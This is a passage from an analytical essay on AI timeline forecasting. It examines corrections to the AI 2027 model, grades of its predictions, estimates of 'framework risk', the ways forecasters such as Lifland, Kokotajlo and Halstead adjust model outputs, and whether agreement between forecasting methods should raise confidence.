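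Lifland and Kokotajlo paid the critic a $500 bounty and agreed to remove that argument. They also admitted that a graph they had shared did not show a typical run of the model. Lifland later said that the corrections might move their median significantly. But he and Kokotajlo still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They said that someone who ruled out the faster curve but accepted the rest of the model would put the chance above 10%.

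Lifland and Kokotajlo disagreed with the critic mainly over whether to model processes for which nobody has data. The critic wanted evidence for each curve. Lifland and Kokotajlo answered that any useful timeline model has to include such processes, and that publishing the "least bad" model lets other people improve on it. A third participant replied that a model with so many hand-picked values is mainly evidence of its makers' intuitions. This seems right about the faster curve, and it means the fallback for such a model will be close to the model's output.

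In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the earlier model with the AI Futures Model. With every parameter at its median, the new model put the coding milestone about five years later than the old one did. Lifland's own median was already later than the old model's.

| Change | Delay | What had been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New parameter values | 1 year | Inputs |
| How AI speeds up research, including a bug | 2 years | Model and calculation |
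| New projections of inputs such as compute | 1 year | Inputs |
| Treatment of the compute used for experiments | 1 year | Model |

By this accounting, the framework was responsible for about three of the five years and the inputs for two. But the five years measure how much the forecasters changed their minds, not how wrong they were. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), which graded the scenario in February 2026, found that METR's time horizons had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the old model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the graph that the pair had drawn wrongly.

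The new model's forecasts then moved earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had cut their estimates of METR's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. In November, Lifland and colleagues all expected that 2027 would bring a Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. This was less than a year after the rebuild pushed the easier coding milestone back by five years.

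Their main reason was the speed-up at Anthropic, which their model had given a very low probability. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's best guess was that progress had doubled in speed, with about 80% of the acceleration due to AI, but METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If the true figure is near 1.3, the model did much better than it seems.

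Lifland and colleagues considered different parameter values and changes to the model's structure as explanations, but reached no firm conclusion. When they reran the model and kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher became February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the dates moved later, because growth between the two months was then slower than in most simulations that matched November alone.

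### Grading the AI 2027 scenario

AI 2027 made specific predictions, so it can be tested without relying on anyone's later forecast. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of its authors, estimated that progress on its quantitative predictions was about 65% as fast as the scenario had projected. OpenAI's annualized revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, against a prediction of 85%. By August, the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70–90%.

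The grade depends a lot on the grading method. In February, averaging by category gave 58–66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the lower figures. Before the August grading, the project dropped the predictions that were already out of date, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, on which progress had been slow. This change may explain some of the rise from 65%, although new data also raised the grade.

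A critic objected that the 65% mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centre construction. By the project's own estimate, AI's speed-up of software research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted by then. Lifland and Kokotajlo attributed the shortfall mainly to lowering their estimate of the speed-up at the scenario's start. In November, after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues judged that the overall acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. How much AI speeds up research matters most for when AI automates it, but is also the hardest quantity to measure, and estimates of it went from far behind the scenario to ahead of it in nine months.

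A pace of 75% would mean that the scenario's sequence of events was roughly right but its speed was too high, which is more like a wrong input than a broken framework. But the scenario also contained errors that changing the speed would not fix. In the scenario, China's government merges the country's AI projects and concentrates computing power by mid-2026, but the AI Futures Project saw no sign of this.

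### Estimating framework risk from five related models

None of the dates forecast by the models above has passed, so the only tests a model could have failed so far are intermediate ones. Sarma and colleagues add that the field lacks independent checks of its influential models.

| Model | Error so far | Apparent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Too slow | Wrong inputs |
| Davidson, 2023 | Too slow | Wrong inputs |
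| METR's trend, March 2025 | Too slow | The trend changed |
| AI 2027 model, April 2025 | Too fast, by its makers' later reckoning | Structure, a bug and inputs |
| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | Too slow, if METR is right | Unknown |

Only one of the five models, the AI 2027 model, is a clear framework failure. Including METR's trend and the AI Futures Model raises the count to three, and including every model that missed raises it to five.

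A simple way to estimate a rate from few cases is to add one to the failures and two to the total, then divide. This assumes that every rate is equally likely beforehand. Applied to the three counts, the rule gives a framework risk of 29%, 57% or 86%. Even if the lowest count is right, the 90% range for the risk is 6% to 58%.

That range is too narrow, because the five cases are not independent. Davidson built on Cotra's model and shared her growth rate, the AI 2027 model extended METR's trend, and the AI Futures Project made both of the last two. Shared mistakes make several models count for less than their number, as they did for the models of the 2016 US presidential election. If the correlation between any two of the five were 0.5, they would carry about as much information as 1.7 independent cases, since

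5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 1.7

People also examine famous models more closely than obscure ones, which could make failure look more common than it is.

The record is still evidence against a very small framework risk. If a timeline framework had only a 1% chance of failing, as the upper retraction rate might suggest, the chance of at least one clear failure in five would be about 5%. Retraction rates describe published papers in general, few of which forecast an unprecedented event years ahead. The lowest count suggests a framework risk of about 0.3, the value used in the earlier timeline example, though the evidence is also consistent with 0.1 or 0.5.

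If a model's input ranges are wide enough, its output already allows for wrong inputs, and the forecaster should count only framework failures. Cotra's ranges were too narrow, so a forecaster using a model like hers should either widen them or use a higher count that includes input errors, but not both, because that would count the same errors twice.

Four of the five models predicted slower progress than occurred. This isn't strong evidence that the next model will make the same error, because one event, the acceleration around 2024, explains much of the pattern. But a forecaster who moves the date later to allow for the chance that a framework is wrong needs a reason from outside this record, because most of these models underestimated progress.

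## How timeline forecasters adjust a model's output

Most of the models in the last section turned out to be too slow, yet forecasters who adjust a model by judgement have usually moved its dates later. They change the model's distribution and give reasons but seldom state a framework risk or a fallback, so readers have to infer what they think would happen if the framework were wrong.

### The first adjustments, in April 2025

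*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) describes the timeline model that accompanied AI 2027. The forecasters used two methods to estimate when a superhuman coder would arrive. The first extended METR's time-horizon trend. The second started from the date when AI would match the best human engineers on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and added the time needed to close each remaining gap between those tasks and real work. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied its own numbers for the second method. Each forecaster then gave a final forecast that allowed for factors outside the models.

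| Forecaster | Median from the models | Final median | Final 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eli Lifland | 2027 and 2028 | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| Nikola Jurkovic | 2027 from both | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| FutureSearch | 2032 | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

The forecasters all moved their models' dates later, but for different reasons. Schwarz's *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* gives FutureSearch's dates as January 2032 for the model and November 2033 for the final forecast. The company thought governments might intervene, a leading laboratory might stumble (by losing a lawsuit, for example), or the laboratories might not prioritize superhuman coding. Any of these could delay the milestone even if the framework were perfect.

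According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Lifland adjusted the model's output partly because he thought the model might rest on confused thinking, use a poor framework or leave out relevant factors. He also gave weight to other models and rules of thumb, which mostly suggested later dates. In the two-case formula, his doubts about the model are the framework risk, and the other models and rules of thumb are the fallback.

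He gave no number for either, but his earlier forecasts suggest one for the fallback. In mid-2024, before he had a timeline model, his median for AGI was 2035. In April 2025 he put the superhuman coder about a year before AGI, which implies a fallback median of about 2034 for the superhuman coder. His final date of 2030 is a third of the way from the second model's 2028 to 2034. This fraction is only a rough guide to his framework risk, because the median of two combined distributions is generally not the weighted average of their medians.

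It is also unclear how much of these early adjustments was about framework risk. Lifland and Jurkovic's models assumed no government slowdown, but their final forecasts were supposed to allow for influences such as geopolitics. The AI Futures Project admitted in August 2026 that its forecasters had not thought much about this, and that some had explicitly assumed no slowdown. Its forecasts now assume no slowdown, so a forecaster who changes a model's date does so out of doubt about the model rather than because they expect government action.

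### Lifland and Kokotajlo in December 2025

With Lifland's parameters, the model that replaced the first one gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. In the AI Futures Project's announcement, Lifland moved the median to mid-2032 and raised his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. His main reasons were the model's unknown limitations and mistakes, and the chance that a shortage of suitable training data would slow progress. The model assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms. He allowed less for mistakes than he had in April because the new model had been tested much more.

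These figures imply a minimum for his framework risk. His 10th percentile was mid-2027 and his median mid-2032, so a straight line between them gives about a 37% chance of the Automated Coder by late 2030, compared with the model's 50%. Even if he thought the milestone had no chance of arriving by then if the framework was wrong, he would need a framework risk of 26% to reach 37%. With a framework risk of 30%, his fallback probability would be about 7%. The straight line is an approximation, and if the right figure were 42%, the minimum would be 16%. In either case, a framework risk much below 15% would not explain his adjustment.

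In the same post, Lifland shortened the model's takeoff, the period from the Automated Coder to superintelligence. He raised the chance that it takes under a year from 26% to 30%, and under three years from 43% to 60%. The model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy, which he thought might matter within a year. It also leaves out the possibility that a company with almost unlimited AI labour would switch to research that needs less computing power.

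By January 2026, his median date for the Automated Coder was about a year and a half later than the model's, while his median date for an AI that matches top experts at nearly every cognitive task was a year and a half earlier. Both adjustments corrected for things missing from the model, so a model's incompleteness is not in itself a reason to expect later dates.

Daniel Kokotajlo kept the model's median for the Automated Coder and widened his distribution on both sides. He wrote that he did not immediately know whether to expect the milestone sooner or later than the model predicted. His intuition was that it could not be more than five years away, given how far AI had come in the previous five. He thought this intuition was probably wrong and mostly followed the model, but gave the intuition some weight because it had served him well before. The arguments against it that he found especially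 plausible were that current models do not keep learning after training and that they need far more data than people do.

If a forecaster's median equals the model's, their fallback must also give 50% by that date, whatever the framework risk. Kokotajlo's fallback therefore has to combine failures that would bring the milestone forward with failures that would delay it, in about equal proportions. This makes sense for someone who has reasons to expect both kinds of failure. It would be a poor default for someone who had only widened the model's range without asking what they would believe if the model were wrong, because they would keep the model's median even in the case where the model fails.

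In August 2026 he again followed the model closely, moving it one month earlier and narrowing it slightly because several methods agreed.

### What Halstead's cut implies

Brendan Halstead's adjustment is the easiest to analyse, because he gave probabilities for two dates: the 70% for January 2030 became 60%, and the nearly 90% for January 2035 became 80%. Treating "nearly 90%" as 90%, both cuts are 10 points, so the two-case formula gives

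*q*(*m* − *f*) = 10 points

at both dates. Many pairs of *q* and *f* satisfy this.

| Framework risk (*q*) | Fallback by January 2030 | Fallback by January 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 0% | 20% |
| 20% | 20% | 40% |
| 33% | 40% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 70% |
| 100% | 60% | 80% |

The framework risk must be at least about 14%, because a lower value would require a negative fallback probability for 2030. Above that, the published numbers are consistent with a forecaster who thinks the model is probably sound but would expect a long wait if it were not. They are also consistent with one who thinks the model is as likely as not to be broken but would still expect the milestone fairly soon if it were.

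In every row, the fallback's probability that the milestone arrives between 2030 and 2035 is 20%, the same as the model's. Halstead has in effect moved 10 points of probability from before 2030 to after 2035.

Some rows are more believable than others. AI already does a good deal of the coding at leading companies, so it would be odd to think there is no chance of the Automated Coder by 2030 if the model is wrong. A fallback of 20% to 40% by 2030 seems more natural, and it implies a framework risk between a fifth and a third. The record of past models suggests a framework risk of 30%, which gives fallbacks of 37% for 2030 and 57% for 2035. The calculation is sensitive to rounding. If "nearly 90%" meant 88%, the cut for 2035 would be 8 points, and a framework risk of 20% would give a 2035 fallback of 48% instead of 40%.

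The 10-point reduction is also a net figure, because Halstead had some reasons to expect the milestone sooner. Preliminary results suggested that Claude Opus 5 had matched human experts at research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, on tasks with checkable answers. He also expected more spending on AI than the model did, because its input data dated from the previous December. Suppose these two reasons alone would have raised the 70% to 75%. His doubts would then have lowered the estimate by 15 points, from 75% to 60%, and his framework risk would have to be at least 20%.

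A forecaster could separate the two quantities by stating the fallback or, less simply, by giving a probability for a date so early that the milestone could arrive by then only if the model were right. The fallback probability for that date is zero, so the forecast is the model's probability multiplied by 1 − *q*. If the model gives 10% and the forecaster gives 8%, the framework risk *q* is 20%.

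### A much larger discount

Some people have discounted a model so heavily that they almost certainly see a high risk that its framework is wrong. In 2023, Epoch AI released a model that estimates how much computing power transformative AI would need and when companies could afford it. With Epoch's default inputs, it gave a 70% chance of transformative AI by 2050 and a median arrival date of 2036. The *Direct Approach Interactive Model* warns readers not to treat these outputs as its makers' all-things-considered views.

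*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* ran this model with figures from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) answered questions about threats to humanity. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but the superforecasters gave 3.75% when asked directly. With the experts' inputs, the model gave 65%, but the experts gave 16% when asked directly.

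Even with a fallback of zero, getting from 53% to 3.75% requires a framework risk of 93%. The experts' figures require at least 75%. This doesn't show that anyone examined the model and judged it 93% likely to be broken. The participants supplied only some of its inputs, so they may have disagreed with the others. They may also have answered the direct question from a general sense of how rarely technology transforms the world, without thinking about computing power. But anyone who accepts the inputs and still gives a direct answer of 3.75% needs to explain why the framework deserves almost no weight. General distrust of models is not a sufficient reason, since forecasters who relied on judgement also badly underestimated AI's progress on the MATH benchmark.

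### Allowances inside the forecast

A forecaster can also build the doubt into the forecast from the start. Cotra's 2020 report estimated the computation needed for transformative AI from six biological anchors. She gave the anchors a combined weight of 90% and left 10% for the possibility that none of them was right.

This is a framework risk of 0.1 with a fallback of zero, because the unallocated share adds nothing to the probability of arrival by any date. Epoch AI's comparison of models put her chance of arrival by 2050 at 47%. If she had spread the unallocated tenth over the anchors in proportion to their weights, the figure would have been 52%. The allowance therefore lowered her forecast by only 5 points, and it could not have raised it. An advantage of the method is that readers can see exactly how much doubt it includes. But it treats every failure of the anchors as a reason for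 delay, and her forecast went wrong because progress ran much faster than she projected.

Tom Davidson's 2021 report on semi-informative priors is useful for the other half of the formula. It asks how likely AGI would seem to someone who knew little more than how long people had been trying to build it. Davidson treats each year of research as a trial that could succeed, starting in 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. If *p* is the chance of success that seemed reasonable for the first trial, and *n* trials have failed, the chance of success within the next *k* is

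*k* / (*n* + *k* + 1/*p* − 1)

Davidson's central value for *p* was 1 in 300. With 70 failed years by 2026, this gives about a 1% chance by January 2030 and 2% by January 2035. He also counted trials by research effort and by computing power, both of which have grown quickly. In 2021, his combined central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036.

The method uses no trend in compute or benchmarks, so its answer still stands if a framework based on those trends fails. That makes it seem like a natural fallback, and it fits Halstead's cut surprisingly well. A 14% chance that the framework is wrong, with fallback probabilities of 1% and 2%, turns the model's 70% and 90% into 60% and 77%. Halstead published 60% and 80%, though nothing suggests that he reasoned this way.

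The prior is too low to serve as a fallback now, because it leaves out most of what a forecaster knows. Davidson's calculation records each year since 1956 only as a failure, so a year in which AI learned to write software counts the same as one in which it barely progressed. Someone who stopped trusting every timeline model would still know that nine months after its release, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year, as the AI Futures Project reported in April 2026.

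A forecaster can update the prior on what they know about AI's present abilities. Suppose that evidence is 20 times as probable if the Automated Coder arrives by 2035 as it is if the milestone comes later. Multiplying the odds by 20 raises the probability of arrival by 2035 from 2% to about 30%. The factor of 20 is invented, and any particular value would be hard to defend, but a factor of 1, which a forecaster implicitly assumes by using the prior unchanged, is harder to defend.

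Halstead used a third method for the takeoff, adding the missing mechanisms to the simulation as extra random draws. To allow for AI that improves chips as well as software, he gave each run a maximum takeoff length, drawn with equal chances from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. To allow for unknown steps that must happen in sequence, he gave each run a 25% chance of a minimum length of six months. Unlike a hand-drawn adjustment to the final curve, this method lets readers see how likely he thinks each omission is and what effect it would have.

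He also reweighted the runs so that their dates for the Automated Coder matched his adjusted forecast. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explained that the time until full coding automation and the length of the takeoff are correlated, because both depend on how much capability a given amount of research and computing power produces. If coding automation turns out to need unexpectedly large inputs, the later milestones probably will too. Reweighting preserves this correlation, which is lost if a forecaster delays one milestone by hand and leaves the takeoff unchanged.

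### Later or earlier

One reason to move a model's dates later is that the model may leave out a necessary step. Lifland and Jurkovic's second method adds up the time needed to close a list of gaps, so the true total is longer if they forgot one. Likewise, any milestone that requires AI to do a whole job is delayed if even one task is hard to automate.

Corrections to that model support the argument. In May 2025 Lifland made seven changes to each method in response to feedback, which together moved the two medians 18 and 15 months later. The largest change allowed for software research getting harder as easy gains run out, and moved the medians 13 and 8 months later. A few changes moved a date earlier, by three months at most. The forecasters then found a coding bug that had put the median date for a superhuman coder about nine months too early. Halfway between research speed-ups of 1.1 and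 8.5 times, the program used 3.06 instead of the intended 1.87.

A missing route has the opposite effect from a missing step. If a milestone can be reached in several ways and the model includes only one, the true date can only be the same or earlier. Davidson's and Cotra's frameworks left out the new training methods behind the acceleration of 2024, and the AI Futures Project's model leaves out AI's effect on hardware. Whether an unknown omission is more likely to be a step or a route depends on the milestone. For the Automated Coder, which has to replace all of a company's engineers, forgotten steps seem a serious possibility. There are more unmodelled routes through the takeoff, because by then AI labour would be plentiful and companies could use it in many ways. This supports Lifland's decision to adjust the two in opposite directions, but it doesn't support the size of either adjustment.

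Errors that are equally likely in both directions can delay a milestone more than they bring it forward if growth is expected to slow. Suppose a model puts a milestone in January 2030. Effective compute grows thirteenfold a year until then, but only threefold a year afterwards because spending and hiring cannot keep accelerating. If the milestone needs a thousand times less effective compute than the model assumes, it arrives about 2.7 years early, in 2027. If it needs a thousand times more, it arrives about 6.3 years late, in 2036. If both errors are equally likely, the median can stay at 2030, but the late tail should be longer than the early one. Lifland gives slower growth in compute and staff as a reason for his long tail.

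An error that could go either way is a good reason to stretch the late end of a forecast, but a weaker reason to move its median. Lifland did both in December 2025, and the shift in his median depends on his judgement that missing steps and data bottlenecks outweigh missing routes.

Forecasters' past views also bias the fallback, because a forecaster who falls back on what they believed before they had a model returns to a view that later evidence has corrected. In 2021, Lifland's median for transformative AI was about 2060, partly because he assumed that people who choose to work on AI risk tend to have short timelines, and he discounted their views accordingly. That was reasonable, but by July 2022 he had concluded that he and other forecasters had badly underestimated progress on benchmarks, and he moved his median to 2050. By early 2024 it was 2038. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was around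 2070 in 2018 and 2027 by the end of 2022.

Some earlier models erred on the early side. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used the brain's processing power to predict human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he revised the date to 2040. The first date was clearly too early, and the second now looks late. His record doesn't support always adjusting forecasts in the same direction. A forecaster has to ask what a particular model leaves out, and whether including each missing factor would add to the work required or reduce it.

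### Counting the same doubt twice

A forecaster who chooses cautious parameters and then discounts the output for the same reason counts the doubt twice.

Suppose unbiased parameters would give an 80% chance of a milestone by 2035, but the modeller chooses cautious ones that give 70%. A framework risk of 0.3 and a fallback of 30% then produce a final forecast of 58%. The same adjustment to the unbiased 80% gives 65%. The 7-point difference comes from the earlier choice of cautious parameters, which the forecaster has probably forgotten.

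The April 2025 model made several such allowances. The last gap on its list was "unknown unknowns". Lifland gave it a median of 5.5 months, with an 80% range of 1 to 30 months, and FutureSearch gave it 14.7 months. Lifland also set the time horizon that a superhuman coder would need at anywhere from one month to 1,200 years. When estimating how long it would take to make the AI fast and cheap enough, he widened his range "a little more for good measure". When he later cited missing factors as a reason to move from 2028 to 2030, he was partly repeating a doubt already in the model. FutureSearch's final shift had less of this problem, because its reasons were political and commercial events that the gaps did not cover.

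A cautious range can cover a mistaken estimate, but not a mistake in the model's formulas. Lifland and Jurkovic later found an error in Lifland's reasoning about speed and cost. He had estimated 6.9 months, with a range of 1 to 48. Corrected reasoning would have given him about 8 months from one data source and 23 from another, both within his range. The bug in the speed-up calculation was a framework error, because every run used the wrong formula whatever values it drew.

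Forecasters were similarly cautious with the newer model. The AI Futures Project's preferred method in August 2026 extrapolates how much AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated the speed-up at 2 times and thought the Automated Coder milestone would correspond to 20 times. Surveys of Anthropic's staff implied that the speed-up's excess over 1 was doubling about every 3.5 months. He used 5 months, partly in deference to researchers who thought growth was slower. The excess must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, so the milestone would arrive in mid-2028 using his figure or late 2027 using the survey figure.

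By setting one parameter cautiously, he had therefore already delayed the model's output by about six months. If he had also moved the output later because employees exaggerate how much AI helps them, he would have counted the exaggeration twice. Instead, he moved it a month earlier.

A forecaster's existing view can also influence the parameters they choose. The AI Futures Project tried to choose its values without looking at the dates they produced, but Lifland saw the results of a simplified version before setting his parameters for the speed-up method. The project acknowledged that all of its forecasters might have been subconsciously confirming their existing views. To the extent that this happened, the model's output already blends the framework with the fallback, so it needs less further adjustment towards the forecaster's prior view.

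To avoid counting the same failure twice, a forecaster can list the failures that the parameters already cover and make the final adjustment only for the rest. They can check the list by rerunning the model with the parameter values they consider most likely, without any widening added for good measure. If this shifts the output by as much as the final adjustment does, the adjustment may be redundant.

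### Whether Lifland's 2025 adjustment held up

At first, Lifland's decision to move his date to 2030 looked very good. A month later, his corrections had moved one model's median from August 2027 to February 2029 and the other's from December 2028 to March 2030. In December 2025 he wrote that he was glad he had followed his instinct, and that 2030 now looked more accurate than the model's median of December 2028.

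That judgement compared one forecast with another, since no superhuman coder existed to check them against. Forecasts have since moved earlier. In December 2025 Lifland adjusted the model's median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, but by April 2026 his own median was mid-2030, slightly earlier than the model's original output. The Automated Coder is an easier milestone than the superhuman coder, which has to match a workforce 30 times as large and 30 times as fast, so his median for the superhuman coder could still have been later. But in November 2026, Lifland and his colleagues expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. If they are right, the unadjusted medians from April 2025 will probably be closer to the truth than his adjusted median of 2030.

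Lifland was right that the first model contained serious mistakes and that they made its dates too early. But the corrected model predicted too little acceleration, if METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic is accurate. The original mistakes may therefore have been offsetting an error in the opposite direction. If so, removing them, or adjusting for them in advance, would have made the forecast worse. A forecaster who finds a bug should still fix it, but correctly predicting that a model contains bugs is weak evidence that the final date should be later.

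In August 2026 Lifland again lengthened his forecast to allow for unknown limitations and mistakes, and again cited the 2025 adjustment as a case where this had worked. By November that example was weaker support for his method. It could become stronger again if the true speed-up at Anthropic is at the low end of METR's range, because slower progress would make a date around 2030 plausible again.

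## Whether agreement between methods lowers the risk

Daniel Kokotajlo narrowed his forecast slightly in August 2026 because several methods had given him nearly the same date. This seems reasonable, since unrelated mistakes would rarely lead to the same answer. But methods that share a mistake can agree as closely as sound methods do.

Ord and colleagues discuss this when they answer the complaint that doubt about safety arguments is hopeless because any new argument could be flawed too. They accept that the doubt never vanishes. It shrinks, though, if the new argument is independent of the old one, because the conclusion loses its support only if both are flawed. In general,

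P(both flawed) = P(first flawed) × P(second flawed, given that the first is)

If two arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. If any flaw in one would also be a flaw in the other, the chance that both are flawed is still 1%.

### Three arguments about black holes

Ord and colleagues take an example from the debate over the Large Hadron Collider. In 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano examined whether the collider could make a black hole that would consume the Earth. They gave three arguments, each meant to hold even if the earlier ones failed.

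Physicists assessing whether a particle collider could make dangerous black holes first argued that any such black hole would evaporate almost at once, which follows from several different physical theories. They then supposed that black holes don't evaporate. Cosmic rays would have been making them for billions of years, and any that kept an electric charge would have stopped inside the Earth, so the Earth's survival would show that they are harmless. The collider could be dangerous only if black holes quickly lost their charge, because those made by cosmic rays would then fly straight through the planet. But a process that removed the charge would probably also make the black hole evaporate.

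Finally, they supposed that black holes are stable and lose their charge. How fast a black hole grows then depends on the scale at which extra dimensions change the way gravity works. If that scale is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet. If it is larger, white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop black holes produced by cosmic rays, would have been destroyed by them long before reaching the ages astronomers observe.

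The arguments from evaporation and from charge both rely on current theories of black holes, so a surprise in that field could undermine both. The argument from old stars relies more on astronomy, so it adds more protection. Suppose the evaporation argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the charge argument has a 50% chance of failing if the evaporation argument is flawed, and the argument from stars has a 1% chance of failing if the other two both fail. The chance that all three fail is then 5 in a million. Treating them as independent, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure each, would give one in a billion.

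### How a shared cause changes the arithmetic

Suppose three timeline methods each have a 30% chance of being broken. If they fail independently, the chance that all three are broken is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%.

Now suppose that a single cause, such as a wrong assumption about future computing power, breaks all three 20% of the time. Otherwise each fails on its own with a probability of 12.5%. Each method is still broken 30% of the time, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3, but the chance that all three are broken is

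0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ = 20.2%

Almost all of this risk comes from the shared cause, so adding more methods would hardly reduce it. Ten methods with the same weakness would still all be wrong 20% of the time.

These are the chances before anyone has seen the results, and agreement between the methods is further evidence. To calculate its effect, suppose that sound methods all give the right date, and that the shared cause makes all three methods give the same wrong date. Suppose also that a method that fails on its own gives a date near the others' one time in five.

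| | Independent failures | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| A particular method is broken | 30% | 30% |
| All three are broken, before seeing the results | 2.7% | 20% |
| All three are broken, given that they agree | 0.2% | 26% |

When the methods share a cause of failure, agreement makes it more likely that all three are broken, because it rules out most of the cases in which only one or two failed. The risk is still slightly lower than with a single method, at 26% instead of 30%. In the earlier timeline example, where the model gives 80% and the fallback is 30%, this raises the forecast from 65% to 67%. If the methods failed independently, the forecast could stay at almost 80%.

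The result depends on the shared cause leading every method to the same wrong date. If it would have led them to different dates, their agreement would be good evidence that it was absent.

### The three methods of August 2026

The three methods that impressed Kokotajlo estimate how capable AI must become to count as an Automated Coder. The AI Futures Model then calculates when AI will reach that level.

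The time-horizon method extends METR's trend, and the uplift method extends the growth in coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The revenue method fits a curve relating AI capability to the annualized revenue of the leading AI developer, then estimates what that revenue would be when the company had just achieved the milestone.

For the revenue curve, the AI Futures Project measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters expected growth to slow and used median rates of five- to sevenfold a year.

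Kokotajlo pointed out that he had only guessed the parameters and had not worked out the dates in his head. He also considered a fourth method, grading the AI 2027 scenario. If progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. He wrote that the agreement was "some reason to be somewhat more confident".

The methods have separate weaknesses. Engineers may exaggerate how much AI helps them. Revenue depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers. Time horizons may be a poor guide to real work, as Naam argued from company data. These problems would produce the same date only by coincidence, so the agreement is fair evidence that none of them alone has badly distorted its method.

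Agreement between methods is much weaker evidence about the assumptions they share. All three methods rely on the same projection of effective compute. Suppose they give waits of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 years until the milestone at today's rate of growth. If effective compute then grows at half that rate, the waits become 3.8, 4.0 and 4.2 years. The original forecasts would all be about two years too early, although they agreed to within a few months.

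The AI Futures Project itself doubted this shared part, writing that treating training compute as a single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught". It had also just replaced an approximation in its code that ignored how much AI was already speeding up research. The approximation would have made the model underestimate the growth behind today's progress and predict the Automated Coder too early. An error like that could move several methods in the same direction, so their agreement would not reveal it.

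The same person also guessed the inputs. If Kokotajlo's general impression is that AI is advancing quickly, he may choose a fast doubling time for uplift, a low revenue threshold and a short time horizon, and all three dates will be early. The project acknowledged this risk, which Ord and colleagues call expectation bias. They think it is likely in risk assessment, where people often want a particular answer. Repeated counts are weak evidence if everyone knows the expected result, and Ord and colleagues mention that biologists believed for more than 30 years that humans have 48 chromosomes, when the number is 46.

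All three forecasters used these methods, with their own parameters and weights. According to Lifland and colleagues, Kokotajlo's final median was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Some of this gap comes from adjustments they made after running the model. But since Kokotajlo's methods gave him "basically the same answer", who made the forecast probably affected the date more than which method they used.

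The AI 2027 grading also overlaps with the other methods, because the scenario's dates partly reflect Kokotajlo's earlier guesses and the grade uses data on revenue and uplift. A slight increase in confidence was therefore about right.

### More methods in November

The three methods agreed in August, but their agreement did not help Kokotajlo foresee the speed-up at Anthropic that METR reported in November. All three relied on the same account of how AI speeds up research, so comparing them could not have revealed that this account underestimated the speed-up.

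Lifland and colleagues then forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher with a new set of methods.

| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate for November | February 2027 |
| Linear extension of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much uplift each gain in capability brings | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
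| Trend in self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |

A simple model by Tom Davidson, which assumes that software improvements alone can cause runaway progress, also gave a date in 2027. The dates agree fairly well, but Anthropic supplied much of the data behind them, directly or through METR.

Tadepalli thinks some of that data is very inaccurate. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made their work up to 12 times faster, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Tadepalli calculated that a sevenfold speed-up of researchers' labour could explain most of the acceleration METR estimated. He later decided that such a large speed-up was implausible, because it would mean Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its AI models.

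OpenAI had asked its researchers a similar question. The median researcher said they would give up 40% of the team's headcount to use current models instead of GPT-5.2, from which Tadepalli inferred a labour speed-up of about 1.3 times. The baseline is an older model rather than no AI, so this estimate leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed. Even so, 1.3 is far below 7. If self-reports exaggerate the uplift by a growing amount, at least two of the dates in the table are too early.

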